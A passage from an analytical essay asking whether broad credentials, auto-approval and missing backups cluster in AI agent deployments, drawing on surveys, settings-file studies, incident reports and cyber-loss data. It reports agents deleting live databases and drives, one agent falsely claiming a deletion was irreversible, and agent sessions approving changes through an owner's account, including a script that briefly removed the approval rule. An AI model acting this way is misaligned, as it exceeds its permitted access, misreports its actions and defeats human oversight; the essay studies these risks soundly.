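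This matters because, as with the two reactor channels, groups create clustering only if they differ on both conditions. In an artificial population where half the organisations have the rates of large businesses and half have the rates of businesses as a whole, unrestricted admin rights would be almost seven times as common in one half as in the other (27% and 4%), but missing backups would be nearly equally common (12% and 10%). If the two conditions were independent within each half, they would coincide in 1.8% of organisations, close to the 1.7% given by multiplying the average rates. Any strong link between missing backups and unrestricted admin rights would therefore have to come from something other than size.

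Neither answer exactly matches a condition of an agent deployment. A business may report having backups that its agent could delete, as PocketOS might have done. It may also restrict its employees' admin rights but still give an agent a token with unlimited powers.

Organisations that use AI are not a random sample of all organisations either, because larger businesses are more likely to use it. DSIT found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, rising to 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones. The average for all businesses is therefore not the average for AI users. The question covered any AI tool for any purpose, so it included far more than agents.

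However, correcting for size makes little difference if each business counts once. Large businesses make up 1% of all businesses and about 2% of those using AI, while medium businesses make up 3% and 6% respectively. Reweighting by size to match the businesses using AI raises the share with all five Cyber Essentials controls from 24% to about 25%. The correction would be larger if businesses were weighted by how much they use AI.

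AI users may also differ from other businesses of the same size, perhaps because they know more about technology or take more risks. DSIT's published tables do not show what share of AI users have each control, but they do show that only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for managing its risks.

### Measurements from outside

Researchers can avoid the problems of self-reporting by scanning networks for visible mistakes. In *On the Mismanagement and Maliciousness of Networks*, Zhang, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) looked for eight signs of poor management across the internet, using data mostly from 2013. One was the open DNS resolver, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone and that attackers can use to flood a victim with traffic. Others included mail servers that forwarded anyone's messages, and websites with security certificates that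 browsers did not trust.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how common each problem was in each network, then compared how the networks ranked on every pair of problems. Of the 28 pairs, 25 had a statistically significant correlation, all positive but mostly small. The strongest, 0.46, was between open resolvers and untrusted certificates. Only one other pair, open resolvers and a missing protection against forged DNS answers, exceeded 0.3. Another 14 fell between 0.1 and 0.3, which the paper classes as weak, and the rest were negligible. The paper's conclusion that the problems are "highly correlated" is therefore too strong.

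These figures compare rankings of networks, not yes/no conditions, so they cannot be converted into a joint probability. Zhang and colleagues did not report how many networks had all eight problems.

They suggested that an organisation's culture was a plausible common cause, since hiring, daily procedures and awareness of security could affect teams that manage different equipment. National wealth may be another, as networks in countries with higher GDP per person were generally better managed, with a correlation of 0.39. Larger networks, measured by how many customer networks they served, tended to be worse managed, which is the opposite of the British survey's finding on size.

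These explanations are hard to test because Zhang and colleagues grouped computers by autonomous system, a block of the internet with a single routing policy, often run by an internet provider. One such system can contain many organisations. If each of a provider's customers has a different problem, the system will appear to have several, even though no single organisation does.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used organisations as the unit of analysis instead, drawing on 3.2 billion measurements that the security ratings company BitSight collected from nearly 37,000 organisations in 2015. Organisations with misconfigured encryption, publicly accessible unsecured services or peer-to-peer file sharing tended to have more computers infected by botnets, which are networks of machines under an attacker's control. This supports the link between poor management and harm, but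 it does not show that the weaknesses cluster. Two weaknesses can each make infection more likely without occurring together more often than chance would predict.

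## Do the three conditions cluster among AI agent deployments?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of all three conditions in the same deployments. Researchers have measured them one at a time, in settings files, usage records, surveys and incident reports, so the observed-to-expected ratio for agents is unknown. There are good reasons to expect a ratio above 1, and others to expect one below 1.

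### Why the conditions might occur together

British organisations that lack one security control tend to lack others, and the same inattention could affect how they run agents. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a new sandbox for coding agents, includes a small survey of 68 people who use such agents. Just over half (35) had never used a sandbox, which limits the files or network services a program can reach, and 60% of those had never considered using one. Someone who has never thought about limiting an agent's reach may well not have checked what its tokens can do either.

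Lack of concern is a less likely common cause. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 64% were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. It also compared developers' concerns with their use of safeguards in 80 pairings and found no association in any. A sample this size could miss weak associations, but it should have revealed a strong one.

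Impatience could lead a user to loosen several controls at once, since auto-approving an agent's actions and turning off its sandbox both reduce interruptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about agents misusing files. Auto-approval was a cause in 80 of them, and the paper attributes its use to people's reluctance to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 41 reports, the problem was a sandbox that didn't suit the work, for example because it blocked tests or builds. Some tools then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off.

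Operators who keep a database's default settings often give an agent broad credentials and have no backup. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested agents run by small language models on nine database systems, each set up according to the vendor's quick-start instructions. In most of the systems, these instructions gave the agent a superuser account, which has unlimited rights, and in some they required no login at all. Backups took extra work. The vendors' minimal backup recipes reversed every loss of protected data in scripted tests on four databases, but an operator who stops at the quick start won't have followed them.

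Some databases have safer defaults than others. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and agents caused no permanent loss of protected data in 432 trials on it. They caused such loss in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL test conditions were somewhat harsh, because the experimenters had cleared a log that might have helped to rebuild the data.

Broad credentials can also cause a missing backup directly, because a broad token may let an agent reach a copy that would be safe from it with a narrow one. Kaya and colleagues placed a backup copy of one table next to the original, and in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses, the agent destroyed only that copy. This was partly due to the tasks, since one told the agent to remove everything not on a list that omitted the backup. But the link follows from the definitions of the two conditions, so it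 doesn't depend on a careless operator.

A hosting provider can build this link into its service, as Railway did by keeping ordinary backups on the same volume as the data. A design that applies to every customer creates no differences among them, so it produces clustering only in a population that also includes customers of safer providers.

### Credentials that defeat approval

An agent with its owner's credentials may be able to give an approval that was supposed to come from a human. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. Manji directed many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which worked through Manji's account on GitHub, where the company stored its code. The company required an account other than the author's to approve every change to its main code.

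Between October 3 and 16, 2026, agents and staff merged 263 changes into the main code, not counting automatic updates from a bot. All 263 met the rule, but for 71 of them the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted from Manji's account. Over a slightly longer period that began on September 28, the account approved 86 changes, all through agent sessions.

For some of the 71, the approval passed on a decision that Manji had made. Manji left others to the agents, and nobody recorded which were which. GitHub showed an ordinary approval by the technical lead in either case.

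The account could also change the approval rule. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Anyone who checked the settings before or after would have seen the requirement in place.

Manji studied a single company, and the rule covered changes to code rather than each command an agent ran, so this is not strictly auto-approval. But it shows how broad credentials can make an approval requirement ineffective without changing any setting a survey would ask about. A study that recorded only settings would count these deployments as having human approval and so underestimate how often the two conditions occur together.

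Claude Code users can also weaken both controls with one choice. When the agent asks to run a command, the user can select "allow always", which saves the exact command to a settings file, including any password or token in it. An agent that later searches the project for a working token, as the one at PocketOS did, could find one in that file. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files contained credentials, including tokens for publishing packages and accessing GitHub. The count covers only files that developers published, presumably by accident, and some of the tokens may have had narrow powers.

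### Copied configuration files

Developers often copy configuration files from other projects. If the originals tend to be either loose in every respect or strict in every respect, copying will spread those combinations. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that 10.1% of the configuration files exactly matched a file in another repository, after adjusting for repositories that were copies of each other. In about three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations.

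Madatha presents the 10.1% share of duplicates as evidence that agent configurations spread by copying, but only a fifth of the 30,581 files were for agents. The rest were instructions for GitHub Actions, a service that automates jobs such as testing. The share among agent files alone could be much higher or lower.

Copying may not spread many permissions. Madatha found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent files, although the detection program was unreliable. Many agent files consist of written guidance on matters such as coding style. Developers never revised 58% of the agent files after first saving them, so a copied combination could persist whether it was good or bad.

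### Why one safeguard might replace another

An operator who can easily undo an agent's mistakes has less reason to approve each action manually. Auto-approval would then be more common where backups exist or a sandbox limits the agent's reach, and the observed-to-expected ratio could fall below 1.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a Claude Code configuration that replaces some human approval with limits on the agent's access. It lets the agent edit files and run most commands without asking, but it also turns on the sandbox, blocks web access, and stops the agent from reading the folders where developers usually keep login keys for servers and Amazon's cloud. One setting automatically approves commands that run inside the sandbox. This is a standard Claude Code option, so other users can make the same trade. Researchers who copied this file would get both automatic approval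 and limited access.

Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six coding tools shows a similar pattern in the default settings.

| Tool | Asks before changing project files | Sandbox on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No |
| VS Code Copilot | Yes | No |
| Codex CLI | No | Yes |
| Cursor | No | Yes |
| OpenCode | No | No |

Three of the six tools don't ask before changing project files, and four have no sandbox by default. If these safeguards were independent, we would expect two tools to lack both, but only OpenCode does. *Harness Engineering* (2026) confirms that OpenCode has no sandbox and allows actions inside the project by default. It does ask before the agent leaves the project folder or reads `.env` files, which often hold credentials.

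Six tools are too few to establish a pattern, and the effect on users depends on how popular each tool is and how many people change the defaults. A missing sandbox is also a rough stand-in for broad credentials, because a sandbox around an agent's files does not limit a cloud token that the agent is allowed to use. Still, the table shows that product defaults do not always make the conditions occur together.

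New tools may strengthen the link between better recovery and looser approval. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The agent can work with fewer approval prompts because the user can still reject the results. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required less user interaction than the agents' usual controls and matched their success rate of 99%. Operators who adopted it would loosen approval and improve recovery at the same time, at least for files.

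Not everyone makes such exchanges. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses practitioners' writing about their work and finds widely differing opinions on sandboxes. One practitioner considers a sandbox the only credible defence against malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Another describes an assistant with full access to everything on all their computers.

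Two other results from the developer survey could mean that developers substitute one safeguard for another, but neither is conclusive. For six of seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others did. They may have had better test environments and backups, or they may have been careless despite the stakes. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Perhaps they relied on checking the finished code, but showing an association would require the rate among developers who reviewed code less carefully.

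### Separate rates from settings files

The security company UpGuard (2026) gathered the largest collection of real permission settings, 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. These files list the commands that the agent may run without asking. Of these files, 22.2% allowed `rm`, which deletes files, and 19.7% allowed `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared repository. Only 1.1% had a rule that denied the agent anything.

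UpGuard counted each permission separately and did not report how many files allowed both deletion and pushing. If the two permissions were independent, 4.4% of files, or about 810, would allow both. The published rates alone are consistent with any number from zero to about 3,640. Counting the files in UpGuard's collection that allow both would give the actual number.

Denial rules are so rare that another combination, allowing deletion and having no denial rule, can be estimated closely without further data. The share of files with both must be between 21.1%, if every file with a denial rule also allows deletion, and 22.2%, if none does. Multiplying the separate rates gives 22.0%, so assuming independence can't cause much error here.

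A count of files that allow both deletion and pushing could mislead, because the list of permissions grows as a project continues. Claude Code offers to save a permission when a user keeps approving similar actions, so old projects would tend to have both permissions and new projects neither. The two permissions would then cluster even if no operator were generally careless. The count would also cover only clustering among forms of auto-approval, not between auto-approval and the other two conditions.

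The files are an imperfect measure even of auto-approval. An agent without permission for `rm` can still delete files if it has permission to run Python programs, as in 14.5% of files, or to use the search command `find`, as in 29%. Also, a user who turns off all prompts when starting Claude Code doesn't need to save individual permissions, so their file could look strict even though the agent never has to ask for approval.

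The sample is also unusual because developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories. Those who don't may be less careful in other ways, so broad permissions may be more common in the sample than average. Missing backups may be less common, at least for code, because every project had at least some of its files on GitHub and therefore a copy of them outside the developer's computer. The sample has no data on backups of databases or of files the developer never uploaded.

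Madatha's repository data have the same limitation. About 3.2% of the repositories had what looked like a credential in a configuration file, but this rate is separate from the rate of declared permissions, and neither measures backups.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for safeguards in the code of 157 open-source agent projects. Of the 152 projects that gave agents several routes to similar powers, 142 had some form of approval control and 106 had a sandbox or other isolation. Even without a cross-tabulation, these totals mean that between 96 and 106 projects had both safeguards. If the two were independent, about 99 projects would be expected to have both.

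The number of projects with neither safeguard is far less certain, and it matters more for harm. Ten projects lacked approval controls and 46 lacked isolation. If the two gaps were independent, we would expect three projects to have both, but the real number could be anything from zero to ten. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether the code contained a safeguard, and an operator may have turned it off.

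Sometimes a condition is too common for clustering to be detectable. *AgentWorm* (2026) examines 36 saved configurations for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. None restricted which commands the agent could run and none used a sandbox, so the data can't show whether the two are associated. However, 29 of the 36 required authentication to contact the agent. Most of these operators restricted who could use the agent but not what it could do, which doesn't fit the idea that people are either careful or careless about everything.

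### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic can see what agents do as well as how people configure them. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. Records from Claude Code covered entire sessions in one product. The other data was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, each a single request by the model to do something, such as run a command or send a message. This sample covered thousands of customers' own agents, but only one action at a time.

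Claude Code asks for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These are shares of sessions, not of operators. Part of the increase could come from users dropping out, since people who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, which would be another case of one safeguard replacing another. But watching works best against mistakes that develop slowly, and nobody could have interrupted the single request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

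In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. 73% of tool calls seemed to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic's post doesn't report how many irreversible actions lack a visible safeguard, which is the figure that matters most here. If irreversible actions were as likely as others to lack one, about 0.16% of calls, or 1,600 in the sample, would be both irreversible and without a visible safeguard. The number could be as high as about 8,000 if every irreversible action lacked a safeguard, or as low as zero if operators had put safeguards on all of them.

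Anthropic came closest to measuring the conditions together when it compared risk with autonomy. It had Claude rate each tool call from 1 to 10 on how much harm could follow if something went wrong, and on how independently the agent was acting. It then grouped similar actions and plotted each group's average scores. The high-risk, high-autonomy corner of the plot was "sparsely populated but not empty".

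This counts against a simple form of clustering, in which some operators are careless about everything. If so, the most independent agents would tend to be the ones that can do the most damage. Anthropic's examples mostly show the opposite. Routine checks on whether systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The clearest exception was a group of actions that hid code in software to steal API keys, which scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many actions of this kind were safety tests.

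But a nearly empty corner is weaker evidence against clustering than it looks, because high risk was rare everywhere. Suppose 2% of the groups were high-risk and 30% were highly autonomous. If the two conditions were independent, only 0.6% of groups would fall in the corner. With a clustering ratio of 2, 1.2% would. Both would look sparse on a plot, and telling them apart would require the number of groups in each part of it.

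Averages can also hide dangerous combinations within a group. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Those averages could come from calls that all scored about the same, or from a tenth of calls scoring 8 for risk and 9 for autonomy while the rest scored about 3.1 and 4.3. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, and unusual deployments are the most likely to be in those groups.

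Claude made the ratings from only the context of each call. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Claude also rated risk and autonomy from the same text. If it tended to rate actions as riskier because they were autonomous, the ratings would show some clustering that didn't exist.

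The largest gap is information about backups, which tool calls rarely contain. The same call to delete a database is reversible only if the operator has a good backup. The risk score also applies to the action taken rather than to everything the agent's credentials allow, so sending a meeting reminder scores low even if the agent's token would let it delete the whole calendar.

One result from the API suggests that the conditions cluster. A human seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks plausibly need access to more systems, so agents might have the widest access on the tasks humans check least. The data can't show whether that access exceeds what the task needs.

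### Incidents of 2025 and 2026

Kaya and colleagues describe two well-known cases besides PocketOS, and the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include many others.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database and told him it could not be restored. Replit's rollback feature did restore it. In February 2026 a coding agent was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. The agent was relying on an outdated record of which cloud resources existed when it ran a command to destroy some of them, and the command deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from an internal snapshot.

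The circumstances were worse in two cases collected by Zhong and colleagues. Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's entire D: drive after mishandling the quotation marks in a file path. The deletion ran without approval because a setting exempted commands that the tool classified as safe. In the other case, Claude Code ran a deletion command from the wrong folder while its sandbox was off, destroying the project's history, including at least 76 saved changes that the developer had not yet uploaded.

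| Incident | Agent could reach too much | Recent copy survived | Human approved the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, a live database during a freeze | Yes | No |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Yes, a live database and its snapshots | Yes, at Amazon | Not stated |
| Antigravity | Yes, an entire drive | Not stated | No |
| Claude Code with sandbox off | Yes, the whole project | No, for the changes not uploaded | Not stated |

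*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classified the Replit agent as having run several important commands without separate approval. The agents had excessive reach in all four cases, but none of these accounts establishes all three conditions. In the two most famous cases, as at PocketOS, a copy the agent could not reach saved the data.

In the wider collection, 207 reports involved real harm or a demonstrated attack. Zhong and colleagues could judge the chances of recovery for some of these, and in 40% of that subset the victim could not fully recover. Some victims lost personal data that had no backup, and others lost recent work they had not yet saved to a project's history. The paper gives this rate and the number of reports involving auto-approval separately. Since its labels apply to individual reports, it should be possible to cross-tabulate the two, but the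 result would describe reports rather than deployments.

### Why incidents cannot prove clustering

Even a large set of incidents selected because they caused lasting harm would not show that the three conditions cluster. Lasting harm requires all three, so every such incident will have them, whether they occurred together by chance or because the same operators tended to have all of them.

The two invented populations used earlier had 75 cases of lasting harm a year with independent conditions and 200 with clustering. An investigator who examined every case would find all three conditions in 100% of them in either population, so that percentage can't be used to tell the populations apart.

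The number of cases does differ, but using it to detect clustering requires knowing how many deployments exist and how often agents attempt destructive actions. If agents in the first population made such attempts 2.7 times as often, that population would also have 200 cases a year without any clustering.

Real collections also include near misses, which can bias the ratio in the opposite direction and make independent conditions seem to occur together less often than chance would predict. Suppose that auto-approval and missing backups are independent, that each is present in half of all deployments where an agent does something destructive, and that a case becomes public if either is present, because people report both unsupervised agents and lost files. The public cases then exclude the quarter of deployments with neither condition. Among the public cases, each condition is present in two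 thirds and both are present in one third. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 44%, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.75 even though the conditions are independent across all the deployments.

Kumar and colleagues found a related problem in their registry of 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system had acted, someone suffered real harm in 8% of those with agents that needed approval for important actions and 54% of those with fully autonomous agents. This looks like strong evidence for requiring approval.

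The two groups, however, contain different kinds of records. Of the 25 records for agents that needed approval, 23 were researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which by nature rarely involve real harm. More than half of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents described attacks or failures in actual use. In a separate analysis of the full registry, Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of record types. The shares became 41% and 45%, though the first rests on very few cases of actual use. They also note that "controls that hold are seldom reported", so the registry omits most cases in which approval prevented harm.

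The registry also cannot be used to estimate separate rates for the three conditions. The agent's access is unknown in all 487 records, and too few of the original reports describe the agent's authority or whether anyone could reverse the damage.

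## Which average counts: per operator, per session or per unit of loss?

Percentages from settings files are averages over projects, those from Anthropic's API sample are averages over single actions, and those from incident registries are averages over cases. In Examples A and B, every deployment had the same weight, whether its agent ran twice a year or all day, and whether it held a student's notes or a bank's ledgers.

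The right weighting depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how many operators to warn needs the share of operators exposed. An insurer forecasting the number of claims must give more weight to operators whose agents do more, because an agent that runs all day has more chances to delete something. To forecast what the claims will cost, the insurer must also weight each deployment by how much it could lose.

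### Operators, sessions and actions

Anthropic's auto-approval rates for Claude Code ranged from about 20% of sessions for newer users to over 40% for the most experienced. Anthropic did not publish how many users were at each level, so the user shares and session counts below are invented. Let 90% of users have 20 sessions each and auto-approve 20% of them, and let the other 10% have 800 sessions each and auto-approve 40%. The average over users is

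> 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22

and the average over sessions is

> (0.9 × 20 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 800 × 0.40) / (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 800) = 35.6 / 98 = 0.36

Heavy users are a tenth of the people but account for 82% of the sessions and 90% of the auto-approved sessions. The per-session average (36%) is higher than the per-user average (22%) because users with more sessions also tend to have higher auto-approval rates. The difference of 0.14 equals the covariance between a user's auto-approval rate and number of sessions, divided by the average number of sessions per user. If heavy and light users had the same rate, the two averages would be equal.

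Neither figure gives the share of users who are ever exposed. The published rates could mean that 22% of users auto-approve every session and the rest never do. They also fit a pattern in which all users occasionally auto-approve sessions at random, in which case 99% have done it at least once. The difference also affects how to count the three conditions, since an operator with broad credentials and no backup who auto-approves one session in five has all three conditions in only a fifth of sessions.

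Averages over users also change when new people arrive. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. If the invented population doubled and all the newcomers were light users, the user average would fall to 21% and the session average to 34%, even though existing users had not changed their habits.

Sessions also differ in how many actions they contain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about 5 actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed an expert. Expertise at a task may go together with having had many sessions, though the two aren't the same. If heavy users' sessions contained 2.4 times as many actions as light users', auto-approval would cover 38% of actions, and more if auto-approved sessions ran longer than others.

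Anthropic warns that its API sample over-represents deployments that make many tool calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

The finding that 80% of calls came from agents with some visible safeguard therefore implies very little about the share of deployments that have one. Suppose 10 coding agents make 900 calls each and have a safeguard, while 90 other agents make 25 calls each and have none. Then 80% of the calls come from agents with a safeguard, but 90% of the deployments lack one.

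An average over calls may predict the number of incidents better than an average over deployments, since every call is a chance for something to go wrong. But a call that reads a file is much less dangerous than one that changes a database. The ideal weight for each deployment would be the number of destructive actions its agent attempts, but nobody appears to have published those numbers for different kinds of deployment.

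### Adding losses to the three segments

In Example A, hobbyists ran 60% of deployments, startups 30% and enterprises 10%, and the shares with all three conditions were 21%, 6% and 0.1%. Suppose that lasting harm costs a hobbyist $1,000, a startup $100,000 and an enterprise $10 million, and that agents in every segment attempt destructive actions equally often. The expected loss per destructive action is then

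> 0.6 × 0.210 × $1,000 + 0.3 × 0.060 × $100,000 + 0.1 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $2,926

An analyst who had only averages would multiply the product of the three average rates, 0.115, by the average loss at stake, $1,030,600, and get an expected loss of about $119,000. Assuming independence makes this estimate about 40 times too high, even though it makes the estimated number of cases too low by a fifth. The loss estimate is too high because enterprises hold 97% of the value at stake and rarely have all three conditions, but the calculation applies the average rates to them.

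Correcting only for the clustering of the three conditions makes the answer worse. The true joint probability is 0.144, and multiplying it by the average loss gives $148,500, about 51 times the right figure. The analyst also needs the covariance between having all three conditions and the amount at stake, which is strongly negative:

> expected loss = joint probability × average loss + covariance = $148,500 − $145,600 = $2,900

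The segments look very different depending on what is counted.

| Segment | Share of deployments | Share of cases of lasting harm | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 60% | 87.4% | 4% |
| Startup | 30% | 12.5% | 62% |
| Enterprise | 10% | 0.1% | 34% |

A campaign to reduce the number of incidents would concentrate on hobbyists, while one to reduce the total loss would begin with startups, where exposure is fairly common and the stakes are fairly large.

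Weighting the rates by value before multiplying them removes most of the error. In Example A, the average rates per dollar at stake are 5.8% for missing backups, 20.9% for broad credentials and 10.9% for auto-approval. Multiplying these by each other and by the average loss gives about $1,350. This is a little under half the true figure, because the three conditions still cluster, but the estimate from per-deployment rates is off by a factor of 40.

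Losses can also be measured relative to what each operator can afford, instead of in dollars. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which analyses US cyber insurance claims, found that the costliest 2.5% of claims from businesses with under $25 million in revenue exceeded 7% of annual revenue. For larger businesses the equivalent threshold was no higher than 2%. Someone who wants to know how many operators an agent's mistake could ruin should use this relative measure, which would give small operators much more weight than they have in the table.

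### One careless enterprise in a hundred

The low expected loss in Example A depends on enterprises almost never having all three conditions. If one enterprise deployment in a hundred were as exposed as a hobbyist's, with a 21% chance of having all three, the expected loss would rise 71%, from $2,926 to $5,016.

These careless enterprise deployments make up 0.1% of all deployments but account for 42% of the expected loss. They would be very hard to notice in the averages, because the number of cases of lasting harm rises by only about 0.15% and the product of the averages stays at roughly $119,000. A random survey of 1,000 deployments would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

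A large company could easily contain such an exception, because it is one operator with many deployments. Its security department might set strict rules for a thousand developers while one team gives its agent an old administrator token. A survey that interviews one person per company would probably miss that team.

The British government survey suggests that the gap between large and small organisations may be much narrower than in Example A. Multiplying DSIT's rates for unrestricted admin rights and missing backups makes businesses in general about eight times as exposed as large ones, whereas hobbyists in Example A are 210 times as exposed as enterprises. The comparison is rough, because the survey did not cover hobbyists or auto-approval. But if enterprises had all three conditions an eighth as often as hobbyists do, the expected loss would be about $28,000 instead of $2,900. The 40-fold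 overstatement therefore illustrates how large the error can be, and it could be much smaller in real populations.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Example A gives every enterprise the same loss. Real losses vary greatly even among similar organisations, and a few cases can make up most of the total, a pattern statisticians call *heavy-tailed*. Nobody seems to have measured the distribution of losses from AI agents' mistakes, so the closest evidence comes from cyber incidents in general, most of which are attacks.

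DSIT asked businesses that had noticed a breach or attack what the most disruptive one had cost them. The median answer was £0, three quarters of the answers were £200 or less, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. These percentiles imply a mean of at least about £300 but set no upper limit on it. One large travel company told interviewers that fraudsters had nearly stolen £500,000. If one of the 952 businesses that gave a cost had lost that much, the simple average would have risen by about £525, more than the minimum mean that the percentiles imply.

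DSIT stopped publishing the mean this year, partly because it depends so heavily on which organisations happen to be sampled. It also wanted to protect confidentiality, because a few organisations can account for so much of the total that publishing the mean might reveal their losses.

Two American datasets show the same pattern at a much larger scale. Verizon's covers insurance claims from 2019 to 2025. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers publicly reported incidents, and the losses cited below date from 2015 to 2024.

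| Source | Median | Upper end | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | £0 | 5% above £4,000 | Not published |
| Verizon | $83,000 | 2.5% above $5 million | Over $1 million |
| Cyentia Institute | $603,000 | 5% above $32 million | $14 million |

The medians differ mainly because the datasets include different incidents. DSIT's respondents included businesses whose worst incident was a fraudulent email that nobody fell for. Verizon excluded claims on which the insurer paid nothing, and Cyentia's data include only losses that became public. An analyst could therefore pick a "typical" loss anywhere from nothing to $600,000. The means are hardly safer. Verizon did not publish its exact mean, saying only that it has seven figures, because it considers the mean a poor description of the data.

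The gap in losses between larger and smaller organisations is widest in the worst cases. In Verizon's data, the median claim was about seven times as high for businesses with over $250 million in revenue as for those with under $25 million, while the threshold for the costliest 2.5% of claims was 22 times as high. An estimate based on each segment's median loss would therefore understate the difference in stakes. Insurance data may understate it too, because a policy's payment limit can hide the full size of the largest losses.

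NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that companies with at least $2 billion in revenue filed 2% of claims. Of their claims, 24% reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% for smaller companies. The larger companies accounted for 51% of insured losses, according to Insurance Insider US's *Large companies make up 2% of cyber claims*. Carrier Management (2025) reports that eight of the 9,171 claims in the financial analysis exceeded $100 million and that the largest exceeded $500 million. Those eight claims, fewer than one in a thousand, therefore total at least $1.2 billion.

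Averages of such data are unstable. Among large companies' claims that included crisis-service costs, NetDiligence put the average cost of an incident at $11.9 million for 2020 to 2024 but only $4.9 million for 2024 alone. A few very large claims could explain the difference, even if incidents did not become cheaper. The five-year average covers just 115 claims, so a single claim of $500 million would add more than $4 million to it.

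Estimating Example A's average loss from a registry would run into the same problem. Only about one in 1,400 cases of lasting harm is at an enterprise, so a random sample of 500 cases has a 71% chance of containing none. The average loss in a sample without an enterprise case would be around $13,400, and a single enterprise case would raise it to about $33,400. The true average is $20,300, and a sample of this size would rarely come close to it.

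For some heavy-tailed distributions, no sample is large enough to give a reliable average. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the mean of insurance claims may not exist if too much probability is in the tail, and that it is generally hard to determine statistically whether a distribution is heavy-tailed.

One possible case comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found over 150 cyber events that each hit at least two organisations. The number of victims per event plausibly followed a *power law*, in which the chance that an event has more than *x* victims is proportional to *x* raised to a fixed negative power, here about −0.74. Events with more than 100 victims would then be about 5.5 times as rare as events with more than 10.

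Because size grows faster than frequency falls, each tenfold range of sizes adds about 1.8 times as many expected victims as the range below it. The total across all ranges is infinite, so a pure power law with this exponent has no finite mean. In reality, the number of organisations limits how many victims an event can have. This makes the mean finite, but its value would depend mostly on events larger than any in the data.

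Henderson and colleagues could not rule out other distributions, including the lognormal, which does have a finite mean. Their forecasts for the largest events are also very uncertain. They estimate that an event 100 times as large as any in their data would happen once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years. The results apply to events with several victims, so they don't describe an agent that deletes one company's database. They would be more relevant if a faulty update to a popular agent damaged thousands of deployments at once.

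A small group with large stakes can completely determine the worst outcomes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves this for attacks on the financial system. Suppose a rare kind of attacker causes a catastrophic loss with probability *p*, and all other losses are smaller. The average loss over the worst fraction *p* of outcomes equals the catastrophic loss, whatever the other attackers do. In Example A, one destructive action in 10,000 causes lasting harm at an enterprise, so the worst 10,000th of outcomes are all $10 million losses, however careful hobbyists become.

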